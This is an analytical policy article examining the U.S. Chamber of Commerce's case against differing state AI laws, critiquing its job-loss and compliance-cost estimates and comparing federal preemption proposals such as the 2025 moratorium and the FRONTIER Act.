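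The 1% assumption is also large for a law of this kind. Young and colleagues defend it by noting that the International Monetary Fund, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey expect AI to add between 0.1% and 1.5% to productivity growth. If those forecasts are right, a 1% loss from the law would wipe out most or all of the gain from AI, even though Colorado's law applied only to consequential decisions.

| Estimate | Starting assumption | Jobs lost | Economic loss | Loss per job |
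|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues, Colorado, six industries | Production costs rise 1% | 40,000 | $4bn GDP, or $7bn output | $100,000 GDP, or $175,000 output |
| Young and colleagues, Colorado, personnel decisions | Spending on HR technology rises 10% | 1,480 | $171m GDP | $116,000 GDP |
| Longe, Florida | Businesses become 1% less efficient, and workers less productive | 54,000 a year | $38bn a year | $704,000 |
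| Crenshaw and Richards, United States | Small firms' AI investment slows by 0.17% | 92,000 | not given | not given |
| Crenshaw and Richards, United States | Productivity falls 1% | up to 713,000 | $53.7bn GDP | $75,000 GDP |

The loss per job seems to fall from $175,000 in Colorado to $75,000 nationally, but part of that gap exists because the Colorado figure measures output and the national figure measures GDP. Output counts all sales, including those between businesses. If a software company sells a law firm a $100 licence and the firm bills a client $500 for work that uses it, output is $600 but GDP is $500. Measured in GDP, the loss per job is $100,000 in Colorado and $75,000 nationally. The two estimates also start from different assumptions, and Crenshaw and Richards don't give enough detail to explain the rest of the gap.

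A bigger problem is that the national figures imply a rise in productivity, not a fall. The expected loss of $53.7 billion is less than 0.2% of U.S. GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion, while the 713,000 lost jobs are about 0.4% of the country's total. If jobs fall by a larger share than GDP, each remaining worker produces more. The two figures may refer to different years, or the Chamber may have used another assumption that it didn't publish. Longe estimated a much larger loss relative to the size of the economy. He also started from a 1% loss of efficiency, but added a loss of productivity for individual workers. He found that Florida would lose nearly 2% of its economy, which is more than two thirds of what the Chamber expects the whole country to lose.

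Even with better inputs, these models would not measure the cost of a patchwork, because Crenshaw and Richards applied Colorado's requirements to every state. If Congress passed Colorado's law as the single national standard, the model would still estimate 713,000 lost jobs. To measure the cost of variation, an economist would have to compare fifty identical laws with fifty different ones of similar strictness.

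### Nearly $16,000 a year in California

The Chamber's California figure has a better source. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that new state rules on automated decisions, privacy and cybersecurity would cost small businesses in California "nearly $16,000" a year. That matches the state regulator's own estimate. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* puts the ongoing cost for a small business at $15,831 a year, down from $19,317 before the agency relaxed the rules. The agency's signed cost form, the *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, gives a slightly higher $16,377. A small business would also pay between about $6,000 and $38,000 in initial compliance costs.

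Most of this cost has little to do with AI. Cybersecurity audits make up 71% of the total cost to all businesses over ten years, and the rules on automated decisions make up 9%, or $448 million. Crenshaw and Richards put the cost of the automated-decision rules at "over half a billion dollars", somewhat above the final estimate. The agency expects these rules to apply to only 5,233 firms, a tenth of those covered. But that averages about $8,600 a year each, which could be a serious expense for a small firm that has to follow them.

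The agency estimated that the whole package covers 52,326 businesses, of which between 6,915 and 27,659 are small. Even the higher number is less than 1% of California's small businesses, which total around four million.

Crenshaw and Richards warned that a local coffee shop owner "will think twice about using AI" to grow across state lines. A business falls under California's privacy law if it meets any of three tests, which the California Privacy Protection Agency (2023) summarised as having annual revenue above $25 million, selling or sharing more than 100,000 pieces of personal information a year, or getting more than half its revenue from personal information. The 2025 cost form uses a revenue threshold of $28 million. A coffee shop with sales of $1 million is far below that threshold, and its revenue comes from coffee rather than personal information.

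The data test is the only one the shop might meet. If it also sells beans online and its website passes visitors' data to advertising networks, about 275 new visitors a day would take it past 100,000 in a year. Some small online retailers could reach that number. Even then, the shop would have to follow the automated-decision rules only if it let software replace human judgment in a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. Using AI to write a menu or answer customers' questions would not count.

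Nobody was yet paying these costs when the Chamber published its article. The automated-decision rules apply from January 2027, and businesses with revenue under $50 million have until April 2030 to complete their first cybersecurity audit, according to the National Law Review.

The agency may have underestimated the costs for covered firms. CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) describes a report for the California Chamber of Commerce, which is separate from the U.S. Chamber. The report found that the agency's original assessment used pay rates for auditors and employees that were too low, ignored large productivity losses, and left out businesses in other states that sell to Californians. The last omission supports the U.S. Chamber's point that one state's rules impose costs across the country, though an out-of-state coffee shop benefits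 from the same thresholds as a Californian one.

California's total also suggests that the Colorado study's 1% assumption was far too high. In that study, $99 million of extra costs led to a loss of 1,480 jobs, so losing 40,000 jobs implies about $2.7 billion of extra costs a year. California's regulator estimated about $480 million a year for a package that includes cybersecurity audits, in an economy several times the size of Colorado's. The comparison is rough because the regulator counted only direct costs.

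### What the estimates leave out

Young and colleagues mostly leave out the effects on consumers, and Crenshaw and Richards don't estimate benefits. If a landlord has to let a rejected tenant correct a false eviction record, these studies count the landlord's time as a cost but assign no value to the tenant getting the flat. Because they omit such benefits, the estimates can only show regulation as harmful.

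California's regulator did estimate benefits, but its number is hard to believe too. It expects the rules to save businesses $282 billion over ten years, against costs of $4.8 billion. All the savings come from less cybercrime, and they reach $111 billion in the tenth year. Americans nationwide reported about $16.6 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2024. Many losses go unreported, but saving $111 billion in one state would still require cybercrime to rise enormously and the audits to prevent much of it.

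The California Privacy Protection Agency attributes none of these savings to the automated-decision rules. Its first assessment, *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024), listed more transparency, more control over personal data and less discrimination among the benefits to consumers, but the agency could not find reliable information to put a value on them. There is therefore a cost estimate for the AI rules alone, but no estimate of their benefits.

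Supporters of the Chamber's position can fairly object that compliance budgets also miss some costs. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, argues that the long-run cost of AI regulation is the products and projects that "never materialize". A founder who decides not to start a company doesn't appear in any regulator's list of covered firms. The GDPR research is the best evidence for this effect because it examined what investors and app developers did after a law came into force. One study that Young and colleagues cite found that the number of new apps entering the market halved. But the GDPR is a single law for the whole European Union, so this too is evidence of the cost of strict rules rather than of differing state laws.

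Estimates of the savings from a national standard have the same weakness as the Chamber's models. CCIA, for example, assumed that harmonised rules would raise AI adoption enough to make professional services firms 3% more productive. Better evidence may soon be possible. Once California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions are both in force, researchers could compare costs at small firms that must follow one state's rules with costs at similar firms that must follow both.

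## What does the Chamber want from Congress, and has it got it?

In testimony to a House subcommittee on 30 June 2026, the Chamber asked Congress for one national framework for AI (Durbin, 2026, *Marty Durbin Written Testimony*). Policymakers would start with existing laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination, and write new rules only for novel harms that current law can't remedy. The new rules would depend on risk, with lighter ones for routine business analytics than for decisions about health care, housing or jobs.

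Durbin's example of a good AI law was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which made it a crime to distribute deepfake intimate images of people without their consent. The law is narrow and deals with a clear harm, as the Chamber prefers. But many states had already passed laws against such images, so the example also shows why people might not want states to wait for Congress.

Durbin also endorsed a privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413). It would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising, data sales and some profiling decisions, according to TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption*. States could no longer "prescribe, maintain, or enforce" their own laws on the matters it covers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had asked the previous July for a privacy law with "strong preemption".

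Durbin says the bill builds on an approach that more than 23 states have already adopted. That is a good argument for the bill, because many businesses already know the rules. But it also means nearly half the states have agreed on much of their privacy law without Congress, and they might do the same on AI.

Durbin was much vaguer about AI itself, and didn't specify in the testimony which state laws the framework should displace, whether states could go further than the federal rules, or what safeguards would apply to an employer or a bank. The Chamber's 2023 commission had at least asked for impact assessments, notice and explanation. Starting with existing law wouldn't end the patchwork either, since states' discrimination and consumer protection laws also differ.

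### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 the Chamber backed a simpler proposal, a moratorium that House Republicans had put into a budget bill. It would stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, whether or not Congress passed a federal standard. Richards argued that the moratorium would give Congress "breathing room" to write one, and cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act as proof that Congress could pass important legislation.

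In its June coalition letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that Congress could use the ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to adopt tailored regulations "as necessary". Congress could have decided that none were necessary, and the state laws would still have been unenforceable. The moratorium would also have weakened the pressure on Congress to act, because companies that dislike state laws would already have had most of what they wanted.

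Forty attorneys general and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the moratorium in May 2025. The attorneys general objected that the bill would suspend state protections without replacing them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

To answer the objection about lost protections, Richards had written that state attorneys general could still enforce consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws against companies using AI, "just like any other digital tool". The text of the moratorium only partly supports his claim.

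Its main sentence, which NAIA quotes in a comment supporting the measure, barred states from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence or automated decision systems". There were exceptions, and general laws could still apply if they treated AI like other systems that do the same job. Alliance for the Future (2025), another supporter, told Senate leaders that the provision preserved "technology-neutral protections".

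Suppose a landlord's screening software gives Black applicants worse scores. Under the moratorium, a state could still have sued under its civil rights law, just as if an employee had marked the applicants down by hand. But the state probably could not have enforced a law requiring the landlord to tell applicants about the software and explain any rejection, because that law is specifically about automated decisions. Applicants who don't know about the score have little reason to suspect discrimination, so losing the notice would have made the civil rights law harder to use.

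Richards was also too confident about privacy. Several state privacy laws let people opt out of automated profiling, and the moratorium would probably have blocked those provisions even if it left the rest of each law in force. Rules that require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine would have been at risk too, and no older law seems likely to have replaced them.

### What a president can do without Congress

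Supporters tried again to get preemption through Congress in late 2025. Attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia urged Congress not to block state AI laws, and legislators left preemption out of that December's defence bill after opposition from both parties, according to Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026).

On 11 December 2025, four days after the release of the defence bill's text, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband programme.

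The president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but not to repeal a state law. The law stays in force until the state changes it, a court blocks it or valid federal law displaces it. To win in court, the Justice Department has to show that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, not just that the president thinks it is onerous. States can also sue over withheld money, arguing that Congress never authorised the condition attached to it.

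Federal agencies also have limited power to override state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An agency can sometimes preempt state law with a formal rule if Congress has given it that power. A policy statement mostly explains how the agency interprets the law, and a court can disagree with that interpretation.

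The order can still put pressure on states. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before any court ruled on the lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, though local negotiations also contributed. Connecticut passed a broad AI law five months after the order, so the pressure doesn't work everywhere.

*U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025) praises the order but also calls on Congress to pass a federal framework that would make national policy permanent. That request makes sense for the Chamber because the next president could cancel the order in a day.

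On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Chamber's chief policy officer, Neil Bradley, applauded them in *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026), but Congress still had to write and pass a bill.

### Two House bills on frontier AI

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would require AI developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and pay for outside audits. For three years, it would also preempt state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

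The sponsors wanted to turn safety laws from California, New York and Illinois into national standards. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), they would also have displaced AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. Displacing that law would have helped small developers, who are among the businesses the Chamber says it worries about.

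On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The duty to publish a risk plan applies only to developers that have also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. It doesn't define "new", but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

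| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | Effect on state rules for AI in hiring or lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws specific to AI | 10 years | Most would be unenforceable |
| Great American AI Act draft | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Almost none |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers' duties on catastrophic risk and incident reporting | No end date | Almost none |
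| FRONTIER Act, with Trahan's change | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | No end date | Almost none |
| SECURE Data Act | Laws on the privacy matters it covers | No end date | Possibly some |

The Chamber complains mostly about laws on the use of AI, and neither House bill would do much about those. For example, the Great American AI Act would leave Connecticut's new notice and explanation duties in place for a Hartford employer that uses software to rank job applicants, because the employer is using an AI model rather than developing one.

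The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also leave them in place, because it lets states regulate how deployers use AI, including through civil rights and consumer protection laws. Ranking job applicants also has little to do with catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

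The same goes for a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants in Colorado or California. Even if the Chamber were right that Colorado-style rules would lead to the loss of 713,000 jobs, passing either House bill would prevent almost none of those losses.

The SECURE Data Act might do more for the Chamber here. California's regulator wrote its rules on automated decisions under the state's privacy law, and the federal bill has its own opt-out for some profiling decisions. A company could argue that the federal opt-out displaces California's. Whether that argument would succeed depends on the bill's final wording and how courts interpret it, but the possibility makes the privacy bill more relevant to the Chamber's complaint than either bill with AI in its name.

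### Where does development end?

Critics of the Great American AI Act doubted that its distinction between development and use would work in practice. In a joint letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, advocacy groups warned that companies would argue that nearly any state AI law regulates "development". For example, if a state forbade companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a company could argue that the law regulates development because complying would require retraining its model.

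Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, wrote that industry was "already running the play" against California's AB 1064, a bill to keep companies from deploying certain AI systems. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the draft expressly preserved laws on use and deployment. A court might well reject the argument for that reason, but a state would still have to spend time and money defending its law, and some legislatures might not bother to pass one.

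The draft also had critics on the right. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The FRONTIER Act addressed much of the criticism by listing the subjects that states could not regulate and exempting laws that protect minors. Opinion changed after the revision. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock, for example, had called the earlier draft "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption, in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Bullock later called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a list of endorsements from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

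The Chamber is not on that list, and it doesn't appear to have published a statement on either bill. In the AI section of the June testimony, Durbin praised a bill on open-source AI but didn't mention the Great American AI Act, although the draft had been public for almost four weeks. In October the Chamber brought small-business owners to Congress to talk about the benefits of AI, according to its *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026).

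The bill's sponsors adopted the Chamber's vocabulary, promising in a press release on Capitol Releases a uniform standard on catastrophic risk "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". But the Chamber may see little to gain from a bill that adds duties for large developers and leaves most of the state laws it dislikes in force.

### Floor or ceiling?

On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause so that states could set stricter rules than the Act's, just as they can set a minimum wage above the federal one.

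Suppose the federal law gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while one state allows 30 days and another allows three. A federal ceiling would make the deadline 15 days everywhere, while a floor would override only the 30-day rule. A developer operating in both states would still have to report to the stricter one within three days, so it would gain almost nothing from a floor.

It may also be hard to tell which law is more protective. A state law that requires reports within three days but covers fewer kinds of incident is stricter in one way and weaker in another. Somebody would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and Trahan has not yet released the full text.

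A federal law that set only minimum standards would still let states pass stricter ones, so it wouldn't resolve the Chamber's complaint that the strictest state sets the rules for everyone. The Chamber has asked for "full" and "strong" preemption in privacy law, which suggests that it wants a federal AI law to prevent states from going further too, though Durbin didn't say so.

The main argument for a floor is that states can respond sooner when a new problem appears. In a letter opposing federal preemption, the California Democrat Matsui (2025) cited Utah, which passed its AI disclosure law in 2024 and updated it a year later to deal with mental health chatbots. States can also learn from each other, as they did with chatbot laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 law within two years, and correcting the same law could have taken much longer if Congress had made it national.

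Supporters of preemption reply that it can be temporary. In January 2026 a group of organisations asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws for a limited period, to keep a single standard "while a durable national framework is developed" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). This is more reasonable than a ten-year moratorium, but if federal rules don't start at the same time, nothing will replace the preempted state laws in the meantime.

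The FRONTIER Act has a version of this problem because its preemption clause has no delayed start, while large developers would have at least a year after the bill became law to publish their risk plans. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its own rules before the federal ones applied. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready, which would close the gap without giving up a national standard.

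A federal ceiling is easier to defend for catastrophic risks than for hiring or lending. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, they offer the same models across the country, and a cyberattack can cross state borders. If the federal rules are at least as strong as California's, people lose little protection when those rules replace the state ones, though states would still lose the power to respond if the federal rules became outdated. Neither House bill contains federal rules on hiring or lending that could replace the state ones, so a ceiling in those areas would mostly remove protections.

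Industry groups also argue that preemption would help the federal budget. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that it would save the government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so nearly all of the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The estimate also assumes that Congress preempts state AI laws in general. The FRONTIER Act would displace only a few laws for a few developers, so it would bring in much less even if Wagener's assumptions were right.

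By early December 2026 the Chamber had won support from the White House but no law from Congress that overrides state AI rules. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.
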